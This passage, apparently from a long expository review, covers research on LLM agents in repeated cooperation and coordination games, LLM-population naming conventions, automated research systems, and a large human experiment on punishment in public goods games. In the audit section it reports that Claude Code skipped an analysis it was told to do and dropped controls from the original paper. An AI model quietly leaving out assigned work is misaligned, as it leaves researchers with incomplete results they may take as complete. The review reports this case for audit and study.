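Models do better when what stands out is visible in the game itself. In the Bargaining Table game, two players see disks scattered on a board and separately decide which of them should get each disk. If they disagree about a disk, both lose a fifth of its value. Two human players earned about 51 points together. When GPT-oss-120B took one side against recorded human choices, the total was about 61. But a rule that gives each disk to the nearer player earned 66 or 76, depending on which side used it, so a researcher would not need an LLM to find this focal point.

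### Predicting a first move in practice

When a focal point is strong, a small survey is usually enough to find it. If 80 percent of a town would choose Saturday night, a majority of ten randomly chosen residents will choose it about 97 percent of the time. Replacing the survey with a simulation saves very little, and the simulation may strongly favor the wrong option. When people's choices are more evenly divided, a survey needs more respondents, but an LLM's tendency to settle on one or two answers is also a bigger problem.

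Simulation is more useful when a game has too many versions to test them all with people. A researcher can test a random sample with people, measure how well the agents predict the results, and then use the agents to predict the remaining versions with a known average accuracy. At the accuracy Manning and Horton achieved, the predictions could help a researcher decide which versions to test next. That accuracy is not enough to predict which equilibrium a group will reach, because in a game like the stag hunt a small error about first moves can reverse the forecast. Nobody has yet shown that simulated players can predict first moves that precisely in games they have not seen.

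## Cooperation, punishment and conventions in repeated play

When players meet repeatedly, what they do in one round depends on what happened in earlier rounds, so predicting their first moves isn't enough. Small differences between simulated and real players can build up over the rounds, as small differences did in Granovetter's crowds. Researchers have looked for this by having LLMs play together for ten or more rounds, and by having populations of LLMs try to agree on a shared name.

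### Two players, ten rounds

An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each other in 144 games with two players and two options. After each of the ten rounds, the researchers added the choices and scores to both players' prompts, and the models could learn only from this record.

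The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games like the battle of the sexes. In one prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 faced a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. But when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

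People who play the battle of the sexes repeatedly often take turns, so that each gets their preferred outcome half the time. GPT-4 failed to do this even when playing with a program that was already alternating. It could predict the program's next choice, and it coordinated better when asked to state its prediction before choosing. These models are now old, but the results show that one extra sentence in a prompt can determine whether cooperation recovers.

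### Five games with human reference values

The broadest comparison with people is SILICA, a benchmark that Bin Tareaf (2026) presents in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. It has five parts: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with and without punishment, a set of bargaining games, the 11-20 game, and the naming game, in which a population tries to agree on a name. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models in 9,115 runs. All twelve are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and are much weaker than the leading commercial models.

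For most outcomes, a model has to pass an equivalence test to count as matching people. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them has to lie within a margin that the researcher chose in advance. Finding no significant difference would be weak evidence of a match, because a small or noisy sample can easily miss a real difference. For public goods contributions, the margin is 10 percentage points. People contribute about 50 percent of their coins in the first round, so the interval for a model's contribution has to lie between 40 and 60 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model's average only has to fall within the range that human studies report.

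| Outcome | Human value | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: rounds with cooperation | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods: first-round contribution | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods: last-round contribution | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game: average offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game: average gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |

In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject the offer.

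In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated in at least 73 percent of rounds and the other two in 7 percent or fewer. In the public goods game, the eight matches with human first-round contributions are weak evidence of humanlike play, because half is an obvious amount to choose. Qwen3-14B's groups contributed exactly half on average in both the first and last rounds of every run. Human contributions usually drop to about 15 percent by the last round, but seven of the eleven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, falling from 15 percent to zero.

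Simple written rules did better than LLMs. When Bin Tareaf replaced the LLMs with a program that contributes according to what others contributed, contributions fell from 48 percent to 7 percent. Another program, which learns to repeat whatever has earned high payoffs, cooperated in 42 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, within the human range. But its public goods contributions hardly fell, so neither rule works in every game.

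### Why contributions do not fall

Conditional cooperation can explain the decline in human players' contributions. Suppose each player contributes 80 percent of what the others averaged in the previous round. If everyone contributes 10 coins in round one, contributions will fall to about 1.3 coins each by round ten, even though nobody set out to free ride.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this decline in six sizes of one open model, Qwen2.5, using the usual game with 20 coins and a return of 0.4. In Teo's human comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 coins per round. The models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 coins per round. Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of the model's answers did not reproduce the human decline.

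Teo also asked the models what they would contribute if the others contributed a given amount. For each extra coin from the others, the largest model added 0.47 to 0.70 coins, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that researchers find among human conditional cooperators. Despite these hypothetical answers, contributions did not decline when the model played the game. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and do not revise it as they play.

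The responses to the hypothetical question do not prove this, because an agent that contributes 4 coins plus 0.6 times the others' average will settle at 10 coins even though it reacts to the others in every round. Better evidence comes from how the models handled the end of the game. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 coins more when the prompt gave no fixed end than when it set a limit of ten rounds. But telling it that the current round was the last almost never changed its contribution, whereas people tend to contribute less at the end.

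Larger models do react to the last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including some of the leading ones of early 2026, on 38 games. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, over 54 percent in the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, stayed below 3 percent throughout. None of these three models ended in the 10 to 20 percent range that is usual for people.

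Some of Affonso's models matched people's average cooperation rate. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within SILICA's human range. But these averages include games against fixed programs, such as one that always defects, so they are not strictly comparable with results from pairs of people.

A simulation that matches human data may also stop matching it when the model is updated. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent in Gemini 3. Researchers therefore have to recheck a simulation against human data whenever the model changes.

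### Punishment that lowers contributions

In human experiments, contributions usually rise when players can pay to punish one another. In SILICA, an agent could spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others, and every point spent took 3 from the target. This option significantly lowered last-round contributions, by as much as 53 percentage points, in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

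Teo found a smaller effect in the same direction. Last-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 coins lower with punishment than without it, depending on model size, whereas in the human studies they were about 12 coins higher. Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, which would discourage contributing. The largest model tended to punish low contributors more. Revenge does not explain the pattern, because agents that received more punishment in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo's software recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

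There is some evidence that other models use punishment better. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The better-performing half then passed advice to a new generation. When agents could punish, those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. Someone who used simulated farmers to test fines for taking too much water could therefore conclude that fines help or do harm, depending on the model.

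### Reordered options and altered payoffs

SILICA also measures how much the results depend on the prompt by changing one feature at a time. Changes that added content, such as a selfish personality or an instruction to reason step by step, significantly altered behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes that presented the same information in a different form did so in only 8 of 71.

Those eight include some very large effects. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, from 85 percent to about 27, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. A researcher who tried only one order would have called Qwen3-14B either very cooperative or fairly uncooperative, depending on the order. Phi-3 agents agreed on a name in 90 percent of naming games when the prompt described each agent's character in a sentence, and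 in none when it gave the same description in a table.

To check for contamination, Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs so that the familiar behavior no longer earned the most points. In one version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earns more than accepting it. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group with special training in reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cutoff was about a third of the total, roughly where people start rejecting offers in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, down to 10 points.

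Bin Tareaf also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating gave the highest payoff in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting could not raise its payoff, but players often defect at the end of the ordinary game, so the most natural explanation is that the model was recalling that pattern.

Bin Tareaf grades each finding as exploratory, robust to changes in the prompt, or transferable to people. Only the finding that populations agree on a name counts as robust, and nothing counts as transferable. The plan that Bin Tareaf posted before the runs included the equivalence margins but not the grading scheme. Most of the human reference values come from students in Western countries, so a model that doesn't match them could still resemble people elsewhere.

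### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a population can agree on a word without anyone organizing it. In the original version, each agent keeps a list of possible names for an object, and the same steps repeat:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer does not have that name, the hearer adds it to its list.
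4. If the hearer already has it, both agents delete every other name from their lists.

Suppose Ann's list contains "bab" and "dof", and Ben's contains "dof" and "kip". If Ann says "bab", Ben adds it and now has three names. If Ann says "dof", both keep only "dof". A name that more agents know succeeds more often, and each success removes every other name from both agents' lists, so all the agents eventually share one name.

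Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for LLMs. In each population of 24 agents, two agents at a time each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they do not. The prompt lists an agent's last five interactions but does not mention that it belongs to a population. The population came to agree on one letter with all four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Populations of up to 200 agents did so too. Human groups also reached agreement in a 2015 laboratory experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, in which participants could not see what the whole group was doing.

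Some letters won much more often than others, although in theory each should be equally likely to win. This happened even when individual agents had no initial preference. In games with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time at first, yet their populations favored M. An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner who chose Q stayed with M 16 percent of the time. In the opposite situation, an agent stayed with Q only 6 percent of the time. Over many meetings, this small difference was enough to tip populations toward M, and a survey of the agents before the game would not have revealed it.

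### How many agents it takes to change a convention

A convention can also change if a committed minority keeps using a different name whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that can get everyone else to switch. In a 2018 experiment with people, Centola and colleagues found that it was between 21 and 25 percent.

In LLM populations, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to change a convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2. Populations running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker of two names without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that this share can also depend heavily on the direction of the change. In populations running on a DeepSeek model, 3 percent of agents could replace one word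 with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent.

In SILICA, Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range. Two populations changed names at 20 percent, and five needed at least 30 percent. The two at 20 percent came close, however, because 20 and 25 percent of 24 agents differ by only one or two agents. The human range also comes from a single experiment. Estimates from real social change run from 0.3 to 40 percent, so there may be no single human value for a model to match.

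### Recall or interaction

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these LLM populations develop conventions. They showed the game's instructions to 14 LLMs and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the choice. Many also predicted that all the players would end up agreeing. Agents would reach agreement whether they were interacting as people do or reproducing what they had read (data leakage, also called contamination), so agreement is not evidence for either one over the other. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes further matches more likely.

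In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the game. On leakage, they point out that every model they asked interpreted the instructions as describing a game against one other player. If agents kept repeating whatever had worked with their first partner, different pairs would get stuck on different names. Switching after a failure would not be enough either, because two agents who each adopt the other's name still disagree, and the population is no closer to agreement. They also argue that a model following a memorized script would keep a convention once everyone shared it, but committed minorities overturned conventions and some Llama 3.1 populations dropped them unprompted.

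A critical mass of 2 or 67 percent is unlikely to come from a literature in which the best-known experiment puts it at about 25 percent. This is a good answer to the objection that the models merely reproduce the published result, but the same discrepancy makes those figures poor predictions for human groups. Flint Ashery and colleagues can accept this, since they study LLM populations for their own sake and not as stand-ins for people. Barrie and Törnberg say that a convincing test would need a completely new game in which LLMs and people behave alike.

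In SILICA, whether a model could name a game when asked did not predict how it behaved, so recognizing a game does not show that a model is relying on what it has read about it. In the naming game, six models at first agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which SILICA can detect agreement. In the five cases with detailed records, all of the first twenty pairs matched on the first name in the list. Every agent had received the same list in the same order, so these matches, which looked like recall, may have come from the list order instead.

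When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions and still settled on the same name as before. They shared a preference for that name, but they were also negotiating, which the fixed order had hidden. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. All the models that reached agreement were still faster than the original naming game, which typically takes about 2,000 interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this test corrects a flaw in SILICA, not in their experiment.

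Agents can also negotiate without a shared favorite. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, checked that Gemini 2.0 Flash had no clear preference among their ten letters, then placed 16 agents in networks where each could meet only three neighbors. The agents' choices fit a rule of picking the letter that recent partners had tended to pick. In networks with tightly knit clusters, the agents often ended up divided among several letters. We would not expect this division if the model were reciting a story about universal agreement.

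### Larger populations and false certainty

We would expect different groups of people to settle on different names, even if they started the naming game under the same conditions. Small LLM populations do this too, but large ones may not. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running thousands of LLM agents would have been too expensive, so they measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, then simulated agents with those probabilities.

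Interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one where none had existed, or reverse it. Populations of two of the models settled on "her" over "his", and those of the other two settled on "his", although the individual agents had started with nearly the same preferences. As populations grew, one word won more often, until above a certain size every population that reached agreement chose it. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge argue that the result should no longer count as a norm above that size, because a norm could have turned out differently.

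A researcher who runs a large simulated population hundreds of times to find the range of possible outcomes might therefore get the same outcome every time and confidently forecast it. The runs would agree because all the agents share one model's quirks. Music Lab's worlds had about 700 people each, and their outcomes still differed.

Mixing different models might restore some of the missing variety. Teo pooled choices from differently configured versions of Qwen2.5 and got a relative spread of 0.179, compared with 0.109 for a single version and 0.200 for people. But the versions did not react to one another's choices, so it is still unknown whether mixed populations would diverge as human groups do.

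## Automated choice of experiments and the reach of their results

In the studies of repeated play, researchers chose the games and the LLMs only played them. Automated systems can also choose what to test. The choice matters for research on cooperation because a rule that helps in one version of a game can do harm in another, and a researcher who tests only one version will miss this. Some systems run their tests on simulated people, some on existing data, and a few on real participants.

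### A causal diagram as a research plan

Manning and colleagues built a system that starts from a phrase such as "two people bargaining over a mug" and organizes its work around a structural causal model. This is a diagram with an arrow from each proposed cause to the outcome, plus an equation that gives the strength of each arrow. GPT-4 proposes the diagram, and most of the later decisions follow from it. The system varies each cause by changing a line in an agent's instructions, such as the buyer's budget, and measures the outcome by asking the agents a question after they have talked. It fixes the equation before the experiment starts, so it cannot search the transcripts afterwards for a pattern to report.

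In the negotiation over the mug, the system chose nine budgets for the buyer, nine minimum prices for the seller and five levels of the seller's attachment to the mug, and ran all 405 combinations. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points. Each extra dollar in the seller's minimum price lowered it by 3.5 points, and each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5 points.

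The first two results follow almost by arithmetic, because a buyer cannot pay more than the budget and a seller will not accept less than the minimum. With the values the system chose, a deal was possible in 45 of the 81 combinations of budget and minimum price (56 percent), and the agents made a deal in half of the simulations. The effect of attachment was the only result not more or less built into the instructions, and it was barely statistically significant.

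The auction has a similar problem. Three bidders each had a private maximum between $50 and $350, and auction theory predicts that the price will stop at about the second-highest maximum. The simulated prices typically differed from this prediction by only about $11. When Manning and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the prices without running the auctions, it was typically off by $93, so the simulation provided information that GPT-4's direct predictions did not. But bidders who follow their instructions drop out when the price passes their maximum, so the price has to stop near the second-highest maximum whether or not the bidders are people.

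Giving GPT-4 the equation fitted to the other auctions reduced its typical error to $39. The equation alone had a smaller typical error, $27, even though it treated the three maximums as separate causes and left out the second-highest maximum, which is the variable that matters.

GPT-4 also forecast 12 effects from the system's four scenarios and got the direction right for 10. Even without the worst forecast, its estimates of the effects' size were still 5.3 times too large on average. These forecasts were about simulated experiments, so they are not evidence of how well GPT-4 would forecast real ones. A later system, *AgentEconomist* (2026), draws on more than 13,000 papers to turn an economist's hunch into a simulated experiment, with the economist involved throughout. Experts and LLMs rated its ideas as more novel and insightful than those of general-purpose LLMs, but ideas tested in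 simulation still need to be tested on real people.

### Whole papers and their audits

Some systems analyze existing data instead of simulating people, then write up the results as a complete paper. A survey of such systems, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), concludes that full autonomy is still rare in economics and the social sciences. The largest attempt is the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich. According to *HLER* (2026), APE finds a question and public data, writes the analysis code and drafts the manuscript, but has trouble with made-up hypotheses and does little to check whether a study is feasible.

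*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li 2026) compares 912 APE papers with 41 human papers from two leading economics journals. In APE's own tournament, where an LLM judges papers in pairs, the human papers won 83 percent of the time. Li attributes about 71 percent of the quality gap to weaker ideas and the rest to weaker execution. Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. LLMs produced all of these scores, and the models that scored the ideas were trained on which journals published which papers. The comparison therefore shows that the AI papers do not look much like top publications, but it does not show that their findings are wrong.

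Three quarters of the AI papers and a quarter of the human ones used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. This method can only evaluate policies that someone has already tried. In its basic form, it also assumes that one place's policy does not affect other places, which is often untrue when people are trying to coordinate.

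Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, found that the questions an AI agent proposes depend heavily on a sentence or two of its instructions. In one early run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about storage, caching and similar subjects, apparently because the instructions limited the computing resources it could use. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and suggested looking at societal problems, 14 of 15 questions were about such problems. Several things changed between runs, but the results give a more concrete form to Crockett's worry that tools narrow the questions scientists ask.

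Fujimura's final system completed all five of its reported runs, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop. Its instructions require the agent to revise or discard any question whose main result follows from definitions or from how the data are produced, a check the auction experiment would probably have failed. Such results had been the most common main criticism in earlier reviews.

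Human audits are a better test of whether such papers are right. In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, update a 2020 paper he had co-written about voting by mail. Claude finished in less than an hour. Straus then rebuilt the work by hand, and Straus and Hall (2026) report the results in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend a Published Political Science Paper?* Claude had reproduced the original estimates exactly and dated the policy change correctly in 29 of 30 California counties. Its main new estimate, the effect on the Democratic vote share, was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the audit.

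Claude did worse when it went beyond the original design. It skipped one analysis it had been told to do and dropped some of the original paper's controls. A less obvious problem was that it still dated the change by the law used in the old definition. This was technically correct, but California began sending every voter a mail ballot in 2020, so the law no longer determined who voted by mail, and a researcher needed to notice that. When Straus counted every California county as having changed by 2020, the estimate rose to 0.9 points.

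In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, AI-led teams reproduced 37 percent of published social science results, far fewer than the other teams. Human-only teams also found more major coding errors than people working with AI. The study describes 37 percent as probably a lower bound on what AI can do, and newer models may well do better.

### Experiments on real people

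Online platforms let a program recruit and pay participants, so an AI system can run an experiment on people without a human experimenter. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) had a system test 288 people on visual memory and mental rotation and then write three manuscripts. Each study cost about $114 in computing, and the participants cost about $4,500. Several of the researchers work for the company that owns the system.

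All three studies found little or no relationship between the abilities they compared, and two of them reanalyzed data from the first. The system explained the first result by saying that such tasks can show reliable average effects while measuring differences between people poorly. If so, failing to find a relationship is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment shows that an AI system can do the research, but it is weaker evidence that the system can make a discovery.

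Auto-Psych, the system in Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, comes closer. It starts with several published theories, each written as a program that predicts people's answers. In one task, people judge which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. Auto-Psych picks the pairs of sequences that should best distinguish the theories, uses them in an online experiment and fits each theory to the answers. One AI agent looks for patterns that the best theory misses, another writes new theories to explain them, and the cycle repeats.

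Prystawski and colleagues first tested the system on artificial data generated by a theory they had hidden from it. The system reliably found something close to that theory. It did even better with strange theories they had invented, such as one in which sequences with more heads seem more random, which it could not have recalled because nobody had published them. With real people, it found theories that predicted answers better than the published ones in all three areas tested, though one area used existing data. The best theory of randomness was much more complicated than the published theories. It had 17 parameters for the group and six for each person, while they had at most seven in total.

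The same approach could help distinguish between theories of coordination. If one theory predicts that 80 percent of players will hunt stag in a particular game and another predicts 30 percent, that game is worth running. But group experiments need many more people, because when players react to one another, the whole group counts as one observation. Auto-Psych collected 23,104 judgments from 359 people, each of whom answered alone.

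### Punishment in 360 versions of a game

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) examines when allowing players to punish one another leaves the group better off. It reports the largest systematic experiment on cooperation, in which 7,100 people completed 752 group games. An algorithm chose the versions of the game to run, but no LLM was involved.

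MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) counts over 2,500 papers on punishment and cooperation. Early experiments, including those of Fehr and Gächter, showed that punishment makes people contribute more. Several later ones found that punishment could cost groups more than they gained. Each study typically varied one or two features and held the rest constant, so the results are hard to combine. For example, if longer games make punishment more useful only when players can talk, then a laboratory that allows talking and one that forbids it will reach different conclusions about game length, each correct for its own version of the game.

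Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once. Games had 2 to 20 players and lasted 1 to 30 rounds. Some let players chat, some let them reward one another, and some let them see what others had earned. In some games the coins started in each player's account, and in others they started in the shared fund and players had to take them out. Other features included the return on contributions, the cost of punishing and whether players had to contribute all or nothing. The 360 conditions formed 180 pairs, each with one version that allowed punishment and one that didn't.

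The researchers used the first wave to find patterns. An algorithm chose 320 conditions spread evenly over the possible combinations, and the researchers generally ran each one once. To test the patterns in a second wave, they drew 20 new pairs at random, registered them in advance and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

To compare groups playing under different rules, Alsobay and colleagues used normalized efficiency:

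(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

If nobody punishes or rewards anyone, normalized efficiency is 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everyone contributes everything. In the game from the first section, four players have 20 coins each and the experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6, so the group earns 80 coins if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone contributes everything. Suppose that without punishment, the players contribute half of their coins. Each of the 40 coins in the fund adds 0.6 to the group's earnings, so the group earns 104 and its normalized efficiency is 24/48 = 0.5. With punishment, they contribute 60 coins, which would bring earnings to 116. But they also spend 6 coins on punishment, and each of those takes 3 from its target, so the group loses 24 coins and earns 92. Punishment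 has raised contributions by half but lowered normalized efficiency to 12/48 = 0.25.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Second wave, most harmful setting | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Second wave, most helpful setting | 0.63 | 0.81 |

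Punishment raised contributions in both waves, which it did not do in many of the simulated groups described earlier. On average, however, it lowered earnings, though the drop in the second wave was just short of statistical significance. Across both waves, the effect on efficiency ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain.

That range probably overstates how much the true effects differ, because it comes from the most extreme of many imprecise estimates, which tend to be partly luck. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for 34 to 37 percent of the variation in the estimated effects, with the rest due to chance. Their tests still give good evidence that the effect of punishment differs between settings, so the average effect is a poor guide to the effect in any one setting.

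### Predicting games that nobody had run

Alsobay and colleagues fitted five statistical models to the first wave. They then used the models to predict how much groups in the 20 new settings would earn with punishment, given the rules and the earnings without it. They gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, and averaged the public's and the academics' forecasts separately.

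They measured success by *R*², which is 0 for a forecast no better than always guessing the first wave's average and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best model, a form of regression that allows features to interact, scored 0.53. Ordinary regression scored 0.38, the public 0.05 and the academics 0.02. None of the 553 people outperformed the best model.

The result is impressive, but with only 20 settings to predict, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics just includes zero. Only six of the academics were recruited directly for having published papers on public goods games, and the other 47 came from a general pool of social science forecasters. The model had also learned from the first wave's results. Even so, a policymaker who asked experts whether to allow punishment in one of these games would have done about as well by assuming an average outcome.

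Alsobay and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered by shuffling its values among the new settings and checking how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling whether players could communicate increased the error by 60 percent. Whether coins started in the shared fund came second, at 18 percent. Whether players had to contribute all or nothing came third, and the length of the game came fourth, at 11.5 percent. The cost and severity of punishment, which many earlier studies had examined, hardly mattered within the ranges tested.

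Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk, and the effect was smaller if they could see one another's earnings. Players who can talk may agree on what they expect and who deserves punishment, and so have to punish less as the game goes on, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Placing the coins in the shared fund at the start made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount, but less effective when they had to contribute all or nothing. Few people would have guessed this difference, and a researcher who varied only one feature at a time could not have found it.

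### Simulating the same games

The experiment is also a harder test of LLM simulations than the standard game. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built descriptions of players from the first wave and tested simulated groups against 250 games from the second. The data first appeared in August 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the results.

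An LLM read each first-wave player's record and scored the player from 0 to 10 on up to 30 traits, quoting evidence for each score. A second LLM then played the game with some or all of a real player's traits in its prompt. Na and colleagues first found the single trait that most improved the match with the first wave's human results, then added others as long as they improved it further.

The final score compares the spread of normalized efficiency in simulated and human games under the same rules. A score of 0 means the simulation matches the human results no better than assuming that players contribute random amounts, and 100 means it comes as close as a second sample of people typically would. If random contributions missed the human results by 0.30 and a second human sample missed by 0.10, a simulation that missed by 0.17 would score 65.

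| Description in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| Backstory based on a voter survey | −8.7 |
| Twin-2K-500 survey profile | 18.6 |
| Every trait the record supports | 62.5 |
| The best single trait | 65.5 |
| The best single trait for the 11-20 game | −68.0 |

The best single trait was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others free ride or behave badly. This makes sense because simulated players in earlier studies often failed to react this way, which kept their contributions from falling. Adding more traits did not clearly improve the simulation. Traits that sound just as relevant, such as making promises about future contributions, made it worse.

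This is probably the best evidence so far that simulated groups can match human groups under rules that the researchers did not use to build them. But the simulations did not have to predict how people react to a new institution. When Na and colleagues simulated a game with punishment, they used only profiles of people who had already played with punishment, and they did the same for communication and rewards. A town that has never fined anyone for taking too much water has no such records to draw on. The prompts also contained evidence from real play, such as a player's contributions, so the improvement may come partly from these examples and not from the trait itself.

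The profiles did not transfer well to other kinds of games. The best profile for the 11-20 money request game made simulations of public goods games much less accurate than using no profile. Within the 11-20 games, the profiles improved the overall mix of requests across games with the same kind of bonus, but the simulation without profiles did better when Na and colleagues compared requests game by game. A simulation can therefore get the general pattern right and still be wrong about the effect of changing the payoffs.

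### From the laboratory to real commons

Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers behind the punishment experiment, told MIT Sloan that "there is a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". He recommends that policymakers run a similar experiment in the setting they care about. An online platform with thousands of separate groups could do this, but very few governments have 180 pairs of irrigation districts to experiment on.

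Even effects measured in real settings often shrink when governments try to use them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reminder letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two American "nudge units" that worked with government agencies, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication. Journals are more likely to publish large effects, and small trials produce more of these by chance.

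The punishment experiment avoids this problem by reporting the sampled settings whether or not punishment had an effect. LLMs are still subject to it because they learn from the published literature. If published effects are on average several times larger than those in practice, a model could predict the literature well and still give a government a forecast that is far too optimistic. Learning from published results may also be one reason simulated effects tend to be too large.

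The evidence is mixed on whether cooperation games predict behavior in real commons (resources that many people share, such as forests and fisheries). *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) used an experimental game to measure how many members of 49 forest-managing groups in Ethiopia were conditional cooperators. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and these members spent more time on patrol. *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) found that Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public goods game exploited their fishing grounds less.

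Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*. They compared people's choices in several games with the same people's behavior in the field and their reported past behavior, and found that the games explained little of either. One possible reason for the difference is that forest users and fishers face a dilemma much like the game every day, while helping a stranger or giving to charity is less like it.

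The Ethiopian and Brazilian results suggest that a game can help identify which groups or people are more likely to look after a shared resource. They do not show that a rule that works in the game will work in the forest. Testing that would require introducing the same rule in both places and comparing the effects, which none of these studies did.

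## Agent-based models for policy

Agent-based models are attractive to governments because they can be used to try out a policy on a simulated population. A government can rarely test a new rule for sharing a forest, for example, in dozens of real forests first. In most of these models the agents follow written rules, and researchers have checked the forecasts of a few against later events. Generative models, which use LLMs instead of written rules, are newer, but at least one group of officials has already changed its procedures after using one.

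### A street of twelve households

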